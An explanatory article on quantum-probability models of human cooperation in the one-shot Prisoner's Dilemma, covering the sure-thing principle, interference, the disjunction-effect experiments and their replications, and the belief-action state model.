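# Quantum-probability models of human choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma

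## The game, the sure-thing principle and the rules of quantum probability

Quantum-probability models of choice are psychological models that predict how often people will pick one option over another, using the probability rules of quantum mechanics instead of the ordinary ones. A standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In some experiments, people cooperate more often when they do not know the other player's move than when they are told it, whichever move it is. Standard theories of choice have trouble with this pattern, and since 2006 Jerome Busemeyer, Emmanuel Pothos and other psychologists have explained it with quantum probability. They use only the mathematics and do not claim that the brain is a quantum device.

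### The game

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from *A quantum probability explanation for violations of 'rational' decision theory* (Pothos and Busemeyer, 2009), which set out the main model in this literature.

| | Other player defects | Other player cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| You defect | you 10, other 10 | you 25, other 5 |
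| You cooperate | you 5, other 25 | you 20, other 20 |

If the other player defects, you earn 10 by defecting and 5 by cooperating. If the other player cooperates, you earn 25 by defecting and 20 by cooperating. Defecting earns 5 more in both cases, so it is what game theorists call a dominant option, one that does better against every possible move.

With these payoffs, defecting yields 5 more than cooperating whatever the opponent does. If the opponent cooperates with probability *p*, defecting yields 10 + 15*p* on average and cooperating yields 5 + 15*p*. The opponent faces the same payoffs and can reason the same way. If both players defect, they get 10 each, although they would have got 20 each by both cooperating. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing their own move alone.

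This argument assumes that the players meet only once, since in a repeated game a player can reward cooperation and punish betrayal later. It also assumes that players care only about their own payoff. Someone who would feel bad about earning 25 by defecting against a person who cooperated is in effect playing with different payoffs, and Pothos and Busemeyer allow that a fuller model could include such feelings.

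Experimenters run the one-shot game in three conditions. In the two informed conditions, they tell the player either that the opponent defected or that the opponent cooperated. In the unknown condition, they say nothing about the opponent's move. Under the sure-thing principle, a player who would defect in both informed conditions should also defect in the unknown condition.

### The sure-thing principle

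The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the sure-thing principle in 1954 with a story about a businessman who is thinking of buying some property and believes the next presidential election matters to the deal (*The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage, 1972). The businessman concludes that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he decides to buy without knowing who will win. In general, if you would choose an act on learning that an event occurs, and also on learning that it does not, you should choose it when you do not know. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means that a player who would defect on learning that the opponent cooperated, and also on learning that the opponent defected, should defect without knowing the opponent's choice.

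In his axioms, Savage replaced this form of the principle with a cleaner postulate, because words like "knowing" would have needed their own axioms. Under this postulate, when two acts lead to the same results if an event does not occur, the preference between them should depend only on their results if it does.

He also thought his postulates were crude as predictions of what people do, and he expected people to depart from them often. His main use for them was "to police my own decisions for consistency". An experiment in which people break the sure-thing principle is therefore evidence against it as a description of behaviour, but does not show whether those people chose well.

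The principle can also fail when the act changes the chances of the event, a possibility that Savage's story leaves out. The computer scientist Judea Pearl illustrates this in *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2016) with an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Suppose the election is for mayor, and the businessman believes that his purchase would help the Democrat, who would be a disaster for the city. Once the election is over, the property is a good buy whoever has won. Before the election it is a terrible buy, because buying makes the disaster more likely.

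The same thing could happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma if a player's move could affect the opponent's. If your choice caused the opponent to match it with probability *m*, cooperating would have an expected payoff of 20*m* + 5(1 − *m*), which is 5 + 15*m*, and defecting would have one of 10*m* + 25(1 − *m*), which is 25 − 15*m*. Cooperating would then have the higher expected payoff whenever *m* was above two thirds. In the one-shot game, your choice has no such influence because the opponent chooses separately.

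A player might instead believe that people like her tend to choose alike, so that her choice is evidence about the opponent's move but does not cause it. Jeffrey proposed applying the principle only where events are independent of acts, so it would not apply to her. Pearl considers this restriction stronger than necessary. In his version, the principle fails to apply only when the act causally affects the event, so it still applies to her and she should defect.

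### The law of total probability

The sure-thing principle concerns one person's preferences. The law of total probability concerns numbers, and much of the argument for quantum models rests on it. For the Prisoner's Dilemma it reads:

P(you defect) = P(opponent defects) × P(you defect, given that the opponent defects) + P(opponent cooperates) × P(you defect, given that the opponent cooperates)

The probabilities of the opponent's two moves add up to one, so the right-hand side is a weighted average of your two "given" probabilities. Suppose a player defects with probability 0.9 if the opponent defects and 0.7 if the opponent cooperates. If the opponent is equally likely to do either, the average is 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.8. If the opponent defects one time in five, it is 0.18 + 0.56 = 0.74. The average cannot fall below 0.7, because replacing the 0.9 with 0.7 can only lower it, and the result is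 0.7 times the sum of the weights, which is 0.7. Similarly, replacing the 0.7 with 0.9 shows that the average cannot go above 0.9. An overall probability of 0.6 is therefore impossible for this player.

The sure-thing principle and the law of total probability are separate claims, though the law resembles a numerical version of the principle, since a player who defects with probability 1 in both cases must defect with probability 1 overall. Pearl points out that the principle does not follow from the probability calculus, because it is about a person's acts and the calculus deals only with events.

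The law also holds only within a single probability distribution, that is, one consistent assignment of probabilities to everything that might happen. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2025) criticise the quantum literature on these grounds in *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability*. They argue that "the opponent cooperated" is one event, while "the opponent cooperated and the experimenter told you so" describes a different situation with its own distribution. If they are right, the rate measured in the unknown condition need not be a weighted average of the rates in the informed conditions, although most quantum modellers have assumed that classical probability requires this.

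### Amplitudes and projection

Quantum probability is a different set of rules for combining and updating probabilities. In *Quantum Cognition*, Pothos and Busemeyer (2022) describe it as the probability theory of quantum mechanics "without any of the physics".

Classical theory represents a state of uncertainty as a list of probabilities that add up to one, while quantum theory uses a list of amplitudes, which can be negative. Squaring an amplitude gives the probability of its outcome. For example, a state with amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8 for two outcomes gives them probabilities 0.36 and 0.64, which add up to one. You can draw this state as an arrow from the origin to the point (0.6, 0.8). By Pythagoras' theorem, the arrow's squared length is the sum of the squared amplitudes, so the probabilities add up to one exactly when the arrow has length one. Amplitudes can also be complex numbers *a*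 + *b*i, where i is the square root of −1, and the probability is then *a*² + *b*².

The state (0.6, −0.8) gives the same two probabilities as (0.6, 0.8) if you measure it immediately, but the minus sign can make a large difference if the state changes before you measure it.

Projection is the quantum rule for updating a state on new information. It keeps the part of the state that fits the information, drops the rest, and rescales what is left to length one. For example, a state with amplitudes 0.6, 0.64 and 0.48 for three outcomes gives them probabilities 0.36, 0.4096 and 0.2304, the squares of the amplitudes. If we learn that the first outcome did not happen, projection leaves (0, 0.64, 0.48), which has squared length 0.64 and so length 0.8. Dividing by 0.8 gives (0, 0.8, 0.6), and the new probabilities are 0, 0.64 and 0.36.

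Ordinary probability gives the same answer, since 0.4096 divided by 0.64 is 0.64, so squaring and projecting do not by themselves produce an unusual result. The two theories give different answers when an outcome can come about by more than one route.

### Two paths that cancel

In a simple example, a state begins at a starting point, passes through A or B, and ends at Y or Z. The amplitudes from the start to A and to B are both 0.707 (rounded from 1/√2, whose square is one half). The amplitudes from A to Y and to Z are also 0.707. From B, the amplitude is −0.707 to Y and 0.707 to Z.

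You multiply amplitudes along a path. The path through A reaches Y with amplitude 0.707 × 0.707 = 0.5, and the path through B reaches Y with amplitude −0.5. When paths end at exactly the same point, you add their amplitudes before squaring. The amplitudes at Y add to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the state never arrives there. At Z they add to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the state always arrives there.

Suppose someone checks, halfway, whether the state is at A or at B. The check is a projection, and it leaves only one path. Y and Z are then equally likely, whichever path remains. Ordinary probability gives this answer whether or not anyone checks. Closing path B would also make Y possible, with probability 0.25, so opening B removes the chance of Y that path A provides by itself. The title of *More Causes Less Effect* (2021), a paper on decision experiments, refers to this kind of cancellation.

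The cancellation can be partial. If two paths reach the same point with real amplitudes *a* and *b*, the probability of reaching it is (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*. The last term, 2*ab*, is the interference term, which is added to the squares of the separate amplitudes. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = −0.2, the squares add up to 0.40 and the interference term is −0.24, so the probability is 0.16. If *b* is +0.2 instead, the probability is 0.64.

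A state spread over A and B in this way is a superposition. If a coin toss had sent the state to A or B and you didn't know which, you would have a mixture, and you would average the probabilities with no interference term. The feature that distinguishes a superposition from a mixture is called coherence, and *What is Quantum in Probabilistic Explanations of the Sure Thing Principle Violation?* (2023) traces the quantum account of the Prisoner's Dilemma to coherence in the player's first prediction about the opponent. Pothos and Busemeyer interpreted the distinction psychologically in 2009. In a classical model, a person holds one definite preference at each moment, though it may change over time, whereas in a superposition the person is not yet committed to any. Choice rates can show only which model's arithmetic fits, not directly which description is true of someone's mind.

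Busemeyer and Wang (2015), in *What Is Quantum Cognition, and How Is It Applied to Psychology?*, describe an experiment in which participants looked at pictures of faces and decided whether to attack or withdraw. Some of them first had to sort each face as a "good guy" or a "bad guy". For one set of faces, these participants answered "good" 17% of the time and attacked in 41% of those cases. They answered "bad" 83% of the time and attacked in 63% of those cases, so they attacked 59% of the time overall. When participants only had to choose an action, they attacked 69% of the time, which is more than either 41% or 63%.

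On the quantum account, a person who is not asked to sort the face holds both thoughts at once, and the two paths to "attack" reinforce each other. Sorting the face plays the same role as the halfway check. An ordinary explanation is also possible, since a question can change how people think about a face without any interference. The objection of Gelastopoulos and Le Mens applies to these two conditions as much as to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

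In the models of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the amplitudes change while the player deliberates. A matrix, a table of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another, rotates a state if it changes the arrow's direction and keeps its length at one. When the angle of rotation grows with time, the probabilities change smoothly and always add up to one. For example, rotating an arrow at (1, 0) by 30 degrees moves it to (0.87, 0.5) and changes its probabilities from 1 and 0 to 0.75 and 0.25.

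### Quantum games and quantum brains

Two other lines of research use much of the same vocabulary. In quantum game theory, as set out by Eisert, Wilkens and Lewenstein (1999) in *Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies*, each player has a qubit, a physical system with two basic states, and makes a move by performing a physical operation on it. If the two qubits start out entangled, meaning that neither can be fully described on its own, mutual defection stops being an equilibrium and a new one appears that gives each player the same payoff as mutual cooperation. *An introduction to multi-player, multi-choice quantum games* (2012) notes that this result vanishes if players may use every possible rotation of their qubit. People in the psychology experiments choose between two ordinary options, and only the description of their deliberation is quantum. The other line of research concerns the physics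 of the brain. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff proposed that microtubules, which are structural parts of nerve cells, carry out quantum computations. *Bayes or Heisenberg* (2025) contrasts this with Max Tegmark's calculation that quantum states in the brain would break down far too quickly to compute anything. Models of choice do not depend on who is right, so a model that fits people's choices well is no evidence of quantum physics in the brain. *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum* (2026) names the confusion of the two, together with models flexible enough to fit existing data without making distinctive predictions, as the central problem in judging this research.

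## How often people cooperate when the opponent's move is known and when it is not

In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported that students playing the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated in 3% of games when they knew that the opponent had defected, in 16% when they knew that the opponent had cooperated, and in 37% when they did not know the opponent's move.

The defection rate when the opponent's move is unknown is 21 points below the lower of the two rates when it is known, so it cannot be a weighted average of them. Psychologists call this a disjunction effect, in which people choose an act, here defecting, less often when they do not know which case holds than in either known case. The "disjunction" is "the opponent either defected or cooperated," which is all a player knows in the unknown condition. A disjunction effect can describe a group's rates or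 one person's choices, and most published figures are group rates.

### The original experiment

Shafir and Tversky had 80 Princeton undergraduates each play 40 games on a computer, for points that determined how much money they earned. The instructions said that every game was against a different student, so nobody could build a reputation or take revenge. *A Quantum Information Processing Explanation of Disjunction Effects* (Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang, 2006) points out that the opponents were actually computer programs.

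In one of the games, each player earned 75 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 85, and the cooperator earned 25. Defecting therefore earned 10 points more than cooperating if the opponent cooperated, and 5 points more if the opponent defected.

Eighteen of the 40 games were Prisoner's Dilemmas, and the rest were filler. The 18 games used six payoff tables, each appearing once in each of the three conditions. To make the informed conditions seem natural, the experimenters told the students that they were in a bonus group and would occasionally see the move the other player had already chosen. The three versions of each table were scattered among the other games, so students had no particular reason to notice the repetition.

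This design lets the experimenters compare one student's three choices on the same payoff table, a set called a triad. In about 25% of triads, the student defected in both informed conditions but cooperated in the unknown one, which violates the sure-thing principle. Each student contributed up to six triads and could violate the principle on some tables and obey it on others, so the 25% is not the share of students who violated it.

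Some of these triads would have occurred even if the information made no difference. A student who defects at random in nine out of ten games, regardless of what the screen shows, produces the forbidden combination in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8%, of triads. But a group of such students would defect at the same rate in all three conditions, whereas the rates for Shafir and Tversky's students differed. Researchers disagree about how much such rates can prove about individuals.

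### Reasons that hold only when the move is known

Shafir and Tversky explained the result by people's reasons for their choices. A student who knows that the opponent cooperated can defect to get 85 points instead of 75. A student who knows that the opponent defected can defect to get 30 points instead of 25, and also to retaliate. A student who doesn't know the opponent's move can't be sure that either reason applies. To see that she should defect anyway, she would have to work through both cases and notice that they lead to the same choice, which Shafir and Tversky thought people often fail to do. If she looks at the whole table instead, she may be struck that mutual cooperation gives each player 75 points and mutual defection gives each 30.

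The same two psychologists gave a clearer everyday example in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* (1992). They asked students to imagine that they had taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. Of those told to imagine they had passed, 54% would buy, as would 57% of those told to imagine they had failed. Of those still waiting for the result, only 32% would buy, and 61% would rather pay $5 to keep the offer open until they knew. A student who has passed can buy the holiday to celebrate and one who has failed can buy it to cheer herself up, but a student still waiting doesn't know which reason applies.

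*Testing Two Explanations for the Disjunction Effect in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hristova and Grinberg, 2010) reports that Tversky and Shafir also found that the effect disappears when people become aware of what they would choose in each known case. This supports the idea that people in the unknown condition have not thought the two cases through. If they had, and still wanted to cooperate, becoming aware of those choices should not have mattered.

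*Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) made this explanation part of a general account in which people choose by weighing reasons for and against their options rather than by assigning each option a value. One of its examples is a custody case. Parent A is average in every respect. Parent B has a high income and a very close relationship with the child, but travels a lot for work and has minor health problems. Asked which parent should get custody, 64% of people chose B. Asked which parent should be denied custody, 55% of a different group also chose B. If people assigned each parent a value, the two percentages for B should add up to 100, but they add up to 119. People probably look for good points when they award custody and bad points when they deny it, and B has more of both.

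The custody case shows that people rely on reasons in some choices, but it does not test the reason-based explanation of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Shafir and colleagues admit that almost anything can count as a reason, so one can find a rationale for any decision afterwards. The explanation does predict that people should defect less often when they do not know the opponent's move, but not how much less. The quantum models are intended to predict that amount.

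### Acting as if the opponent will follow

Shafir and Tversky also noticed that some people act as though their own choice could influence the other player's, which they called quasi-magical thinking. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) contrasts this with magical thinking, the mistaken belief that an action affects an outcome. Someone who thinks quasi-magically does not hold that belief, and would say so if asked, but acts as if she did.

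A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma might reason that the opponent is a student much like her and is probably thinking the same way. If she leans towards cooperating, so will the opponent, and both will get 75. If she leans towards defecting, so will the opponent, and both will get 30. With these payoffs, cooperating would pay better on average if the opponent matched the player's move more than about 57% of the time, so cooperation could look attractive to a player who acted as if she had even a modest influence on the opponent's choice. Once she knows the opponent's move, there is nothing left to influence and this reasoning loses its appeal. That fits the high defection rates in both informed conditions.

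Shafir and Tversky saw the same failure to think case by case in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from philosophy. A very reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to also take an open box containing a small sum. Whatever the predictor did, you get more by taking both boxes, but many people take only the closed one, as if their choice could still affect what is in it.

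The two explanations could both be true, but they lead to different predictions. If people cooperate because they have not thought through the cases, making the game easier should reduce the effect. If they cooperate because of quasi-magical thinking, stressing that the opponent's move is already fixed should reduce it. Hristova and Grinberg tested both predictions.

### Repeats of the experiment

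Busemeyer and colleagues repeated the original design with 88 students at Indiana University, except that they told the students truthfully that their opponents were computer programs. Each student again played 40 games and earned between $5 and $20 depending on the results. Eighteen of the games were Prisoner's Dilemmas made from six payoff tables, which gave 528 triads in total. The students defected in 91% of games when told that the program had defected, 84% when told that it had cooperated, and 66% when not told its move. The 66% rate differed from each of the other two by far more than chance would explain.

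These rates are close to the original ones, so the effect does not require people to believe they are playing another human. Concern for the opponent's earnings does not easily explain people's choices when the opponent is a program. Quasi-magical thinking also seems a less natural explanation, although Busemeyer and colleagues suggest that people may treat computers as like-minded too.

The order of the conditions weakens the result, because each payoff table appeared first in the unknown condition and only later in the two informed conditions. People often cooperate less as they play more rounds of games like this one, so some of the extra cooperation in the unknown condition may be there because that condition came first. The design cannot separate the effect of order from the effect of not knowing the opponent's move.

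Li and Taplin (2002), in *Examining whether there is a disjunction effect in prisoner's dilemma games*, had already found a much smaller gap. Their experiment also used computer programs that posed as people. The defection rate was 83% when players were told that the opponent had defected, 66% when told that the opponent had cooperated, and 60% when the move was unknown. The unknown rate was again the lowest, but only by 6 points, and Busemeyer and colleagues regarded this as a minor violation. Busemeyer and colleagues' comparison also includes a 1999 study by Rachel Croson, one of the experiments that ask players to predict the opponent's move.

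Li and Taplin, later with Zhang, proposed an explanation they called "equate-to-differentiate". A player who finds it hard to compare her own payoffs treats them as equal and decides by the other player's payoffs. With the example payoffs used by Busemeyer and colleagues, which also appear in Pothos and Busemeyer's table, cooperating gives the player 5 points fewer and the opponent 15 more, whatever the opponent does. A player who ignores her own 5-point loss and considers the opponent's 15-point gain will cooperate. The theory also requires that people ignore their own payoffs more readily when they do not know the opponent's move. This is plausible because they then have four payoffs of their own to compare instead of two.

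Hristova and Grinberg tested whether the effect comes from the difficulty of the game. They wrote six payoff tables with almost the same cooperation index, which is the gap between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection divided by the gap between the best and worst payoffs. Three tables had round numbers, such as 100, 90, 40 and 30, which give an index of 50/70, or 0.71. The other three had awkward numbers, such as 106, 94, 41 and 32, which give 53/74, or 0.72. The two sets are practically the same in game theory, but the awkward numbers are harder to compare at a glance.

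In the first experiment, 33 people played against a computer program. With the awkward numbers, they cooperated in 27% of games when they did not know the program's move, 11% when told it had cooperated and 12% when told it had defected, a clear disjunction effect. With the round numbers, the rates were 20%, 16% and 6%. Cooperation was still highest when the move was unknown, but the difference between 20% and 16% was not statistically significant.

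Hristova and Grinberg conclude that complexity matters a great deal, but their evidence is suggestive at best. They tested the conditions separately within each set of tables. Finding a significant 15-point gap in one set and a nonsignificant 4-point gap in another does not show that the two gaps differ. With 33 people, a real but small effect could easily miss significance.

They also recorded where people looked. People spent longer on the awkward payoffs than on the round ones (2.27 seconds against 1.88), so the awkward ones took more effort. When people knew the program's move, they mostly looked at the two payoffs that were still possible. Informed players therefore had a simpler problem to solve than players who didn't know the move, as the reason-based and complexity explanations both assume.

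In the second experiment, 27 people played the same games, but were also told that the program had chosen all its moves before the session began. This should discourage quasi-magical thinking, because nobody can influence a move that is already made. With the awkward numbers, people cooperated in 21% of games in the unknown condition, 12% when told that the program had cooperated and 7% when told that it had defected. The difference between 21% and 12% was not significant. With the round numbers, the rates were 14%, 16% and 10%, so the unknown rate lay between the two informed rates and there was no disjunction effect.

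The drop fits the quasi-magical explanation, but the added sentence may have had other effects. People in the second experiment looked at their payoffs for about a third less time (1.42 seconds against 2.08), so they may have been playing faster or caring less about the details. The comparison is also between two groups in separate experiments.

*Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* (2026) reports the newest test, which used far more rounds than earlier ones. Researchers at several Chinese universities had 72 students each play 150 one-shot games, 50 in each of three conditions, in random order. They had recruited 91 students but left out 19 who responded too fast or gave nearly the same answer throughout. The students believed they faced a new anonymous opponent on the local network in each game, but there were no opponents. They defected in 80.1% of games when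 told that the opponent had defected, 69.9% when told that the opponent had cooperated, and 64.1% when told nothing. All three differences were significant.

Because the order was random, this result avoids the problem of the unknown condition coming first. The gap between the unknown rate and the nearer informed rate is only about 6 points, similar to Li and Taplin's and well below the 18 points that Busemeyer and colleagues found. The order of conditions might explain part of that difference, but the experiments also differ in payoffs, instructions and number of rounds.

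More than a week earlier, the researchers had also measured how much each student cared about other people's earnings by asking them to divide money between themselves and a stranger. The 12 most selfish students showed hardly any effect, defecting about as often in the unknown condition as when told that the opponent had cooperated. Compared with when they were told nothing, the 48 students in the middle defected 18 points more often when told that the opponent had defected and 7 points more often when told that the opponent had cooperated. The 12 most generous students had nearly the same gaps, but with so few people the smaller gap was not significant. So a group's rate of cooperation in the unknown condition can average over people who respond quite differently to the same information.

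### The two-stage gamble

Tversky and Shafir found an even larger effect in a choice with no other player. They offered people a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and told them they had already played it once. Of those told they had won, 69% wanted to play again, as did 59% of those told they had lost. When people did not know the result, only 36% wanted to play again. As with the holiday, the explanation is that a winner can afford the risk and a loser wants the money back, while someone who does not know the result has neither reason to play.

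The gamble is especially important to the case for quantum models because it seems to rule out the simple explanation that people who do not know the opponent's move are confused, and some of them just guess. Guessing pulls any rate towards 50%. If players would otherwise defect in 90% of games, they would have to guess in about two thirds of them to bring the rate down to 63%, which is a lot, but possible. But guessing can't pull a rate past 50%, and the rate in the gamble fell from 59% or more to 36%. Busemeyer and colleagues rejected the guessing explanation for this reason.

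Other researchers have struggled to reproduce the gamble result. In *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles*, Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos (2020) ran the experiment online with 1,119 people, showing them gambles with known and unknown first outcomes in separate blocks. Whether people gambled less or more when they did not know the first outcome depended on which block came first. The effect therefore cannot be a fixed feature of how people handle uncertainty, and any explanation of it must account for the order of the questions.

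Ziano and colleagues (2021) repeated both the holiday problem and the gamble. They measured each effect with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the condition makes no difference to what people choose and 1 when it determines their choice. The holiday effect was slightly larger than in the original, at 0.30 against 0.22. The gamble effect shrank from 0.26 to 0.11, and its confidence interval included zero. FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

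This matters for the Prisoner's Dilemma because the experiments on that game alone do little to exclude guessing. In all the experiments in the table below, defection in the unknown condition was between 60% and 86%, which is above 50% and so does not rule out guessing. In Croson's study it was only 30%, but it was 32% when players knew that the opponent had cooperated, and a drop of 2 points is too small to rule out guessing. If the gamble result does not hold up, the argument against guessing loses its main support, and a model of the Prisoner's Dilemma has to do better than guessing in other ways, such as predicting the effect of changing the payoffs.

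### The rates side by side

The table gives defection rates as percentages, except in the last row, which gives the percentage of people who chose to play the gamble again. The last column shows how far the rate in the unknown condition is below the lower of the rates in the two known conditions.

| Experiment | Told that the opponent defected | Told that the opponent cooperated | Unknown | Gap in points |
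|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 97 | 84 | 63 | 21 |
| Li and Taplin | 83 | 66 | 60 | 6 |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 91 | 84 | 66 | 18 |
| Hristova and Grinberg, awkward payoffs | 88 | 89 | 73 | 15 |
| Hristova and Grinberg, round payoffs | 94 | 84 | 80 | 4 |
| Hristova and Grinberg, awkward payoffs, moves fixed in advance | 93 | 88 | 79 | 9 |
| Hristova and Grinberg, round payoffs, moves fixed in advance | 90 | 84 | 86 | none (2 above) |
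| *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* | 80.1 | 69.9 | 64.1 | 5.8 |
| Two-stage gamble, Tversky and Shafir | 69 (told that they won) | 59 (told that they lost) | 36 | 23 |

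## Representing a belief about the opponent and an intended action in one state

A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma has a belief about what the opponent will do and an intended action of her own. Pothos and Busemeyer's 2009 model represents both in a single belief-action state, a list of four amplitudes, one for each combination of belief and action. Information about the opponent's move changes this state by projection.

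### The four pairs

The label for each pair gives the move the player expects from the opponent, then the move the player intends to make, with D for defect and C for cooperate. In CD, the player expects the opponent to cooperate and intends to defect. The last three columns of the table give the amplitudes at the start of deliberation in each condition of the experiment.

| Pair | Expected move of the opponent | Player's intended move | Move unknown | Told that the opponent defected | Told that the opponent cooperated |
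|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD | defect | defect | 1/2 | 1/√2 | 0 |
| DC | defect | cooperate | 1/2 | 1/√2 | 0 |
| CD | cooperate | defect | 1/2 | 0 | 1/√2 |
| CC | cooperate | cooperate | 1/2 | 0 | 1/√2 |

A player who does not know the opponent's move starts with an amplitude of 1/2 on each of the four pairs of belief and action, so each pair has probability 1/4. She expects the opponent to defect with probability 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and intends to defect herself with the same probability.

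These equal amplitudes are a simplification. Busemeyer, Asano and Lu (2025), in *Explaining interference effects in prisoner dilemma games*, write the starting state more generally as (*f*, *f*, *g*, *g*)/√2, where *f*² + *g*² = 1. If *f* = 0.8 and *g* = 0.6, the player expects defection with probability 0.64. They report that 45% and 42% of the players in Croson's two experiments predicted that the opponent would cooperate, so an even split between the two beliefs is roughly accurate. The even split between the two intentions is just a neutral starting point.

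If the player learns that the opponent defected, projection leaves (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), which becomes (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 when rescaled to length one. If she learns that the opponent cooperated, the same steps give (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2.

After projection, the player is certain of the opponent's move but still evenly split about her own. Projection alone therefore predicts 50% defection in all three conditions, so any difference between them must arise during deliberation, when the model rotates the state according to the payoffs. Busemeyer, Asano and Lu apply the same projection to a player who only predicts the opponent's move. This is a strong assumption because it makes a player who guesses that the opponent will cooperate as certain as one who hears it from the experimenter.

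### Adding two states or averaging two groups

The uninformed state is the sum of the two informed states, rescaled to length one. Adding (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2 gives (1, 1, 1, 1)/√2, which has squared length 2. Dividing by √2 gives (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2).

A mixture can give the same probabilities as this superposition. Suppose a group of players don't know the opponent's move, but half are sure that the opponent defected and half are sure that the opponent cooperated. Each player is evenly split about their own move. Averaging the probabilities for the two halves, (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2), gives 1/4 for every pair of belief and action, the same as for the uninformed player. Asking people at that moment what they expected and intended therefore could not distinguish a superposition from a mixture.

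In general, a superposition and a mixture can give identical probabilities in one measurement but different probabilities in another. *On Quantum Statistical Inference, II* gives an example with an equal superposition and an equal mixture of two states. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) notes that letting the state change before measuring it can serve the same purpose as using a different kind of measurement. In models of the Prisoner's Dilemma, this change represents the player's deliberation.

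An example with invented numbers shows how the two come apart. Suppose that by the time a player chooses, deliberation has given her these amplitudes on the two pairs in which she defects:

- 0.8 on DD and 0.4 on CD, if she knew that the opponent defected
- 0.2 on DD and −0.8 on CD, if she knew that the opponent cooperated

The model lets deliberation shift beliefs as well as intentions, so a player who heard that the opponent defected can end up with some amplitude on CD. She defects with probability 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 if she knows that the opponent defected, and 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68 if she knows that the opponent cooperated. In the mixed room, the defection rate is the average of these two probabilities, 0.74.

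For the uninformed player, we add the amplitudes before squaring them. Rotating a sum of two states gives the same result as rotating each and then adding, so her final amplitudes are (0.8 + 0.2)/√2 = 0.71 on DD and (0.4 − 0.8)/√2 = −0.28 on CD. The squares are 0.50 and 0.08, so she defects with probability 0.58, which is below both informed rates. The interference term is 0.58 − 0.74 = −0.16, where 0.74 is the average of the informed rates.

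Pothos and Busemeyer use the plus sign in the starting state, and this choice also affects the predicted probability of defection. A player who started from (1/2, 1/2, −1/2, −1/2) would also have probability 1/4 on every pair, but with the same deliberation she would defect with probability 0.90. No question about her beliefs or intentions at the start could distinguish the two states.

### What it means for a mind to be superposed

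Each player in the room has a settled expectation about the opponent, even if an observer does not know which. The uninformed player in the quantum model has no settled expectation. Pothos and Busemeyer (2013), in *Can quantum probability provide a new direction for cognitive modeling?*, conclude that a question and its context help to produce her answer, so she is not reporting one she already had.

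Widdows, Rani and Pothos (2023), in *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making*, put the same idea in terms of logic. In ordinary logic, if "the opponent cooperated or the opponent defected" is true, one of its halves is true. The quantum "or" can also be true of a superposition, in which neither half is true.

*Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) uses the example of a voter who is not an independent but has not yet cast her vote. If she were a Democrat or a Republican and we didn't know which, her chance of being a moderate would be an average of the two parties' chances, so it would be above zero if either party had any moderates. In the paper's superposed state, it is zero. The paper links superposition to a common view in psychology, that people construct many of their preferences when they have to choose.

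But classical theory also allows people to have unsettled expectations. A player can think the opponent is as likely to cooperate as to defect, just as she can give even odds on a coin that someone has tossed and covered. The psychologist Tim Rakow used the covered coin in a commentary published with Pothos and Busemeyer's 2013 article, and asked what superposition adds once we accept that people have incomplete information. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it changes the predicted rate of defection. If we treat the even-odds player as an average of a player who knows the opponent cooperated and one who knows the opponent defected, she defects at a rate between theirs, while a superposed player can defect less than either. This only partly answers Rakow, who also thinks that familiar limits on memory and attention can explain the behaviour that quantum models explain by interference.

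In another commentary on the article, Timothy Pleskac, Peter Kvam and Shuli Yu objected that superposition seems "almost uninterpretable". Psychologists usually explain a choice by pointing to information in the person's mind that leads to it. If a superposed mind is "in no state at all", as they put it, it is hard to see what that information could be. They suspected that quantum models would succeed mainly through their predictions rather than their account of the mind.

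Pothos and Busemeyer replied that a state superposed with respect to one question may have a definite value for another, and that its position relative to all the possible answers determines every probability in the model. This answers the charge that the state is empty, because the uninformed player's four amplitudes are as exact as those of an informed player. But what the state is like psychologically remains unclear. In principle, the uninformed player has a definite answer to some question, but that question is hard to put into ordinary words. Navarro and Fuss (2013), in *What are the mechanics of quantum cognition?*, likewise argued that basic mechanisms such as interference need clear interpretations.

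### Separable and entangled states

In a separable state, belief and intention each have their own amplitudes, and the amplitude of a belief-intention pair is the product of the two. Suppose a player's belief has amplitudes 0.6 for "the opponent defects" and 0.8 for "the opponent cooperates", and her intention has 0.8 for defecting and 0.6 for cooperating. The amplitudes for her defecting and cooperating are then 0.48 and 0.36 paired with the belief that the opponent defects, and 0.64 and 0.48 paired with the belief that the opponent cooperates. Whichever move she expects, she intends to defect with probability 0.64, so learning her belief doesn't help predict her intention. All three starting states in the table are separable.

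An entangled state is one that we cannot build by multiplying in this way. An example is (DD + CC)/√2, which has amplitude 1/√2 on both DD and CC and zero on the other two pairs. A player in this state is equally likely to expect either move, and her intended move always matches the one she expects. If she turns out to expect defection, projection leaves only DD, so she is certain to intend to defect.

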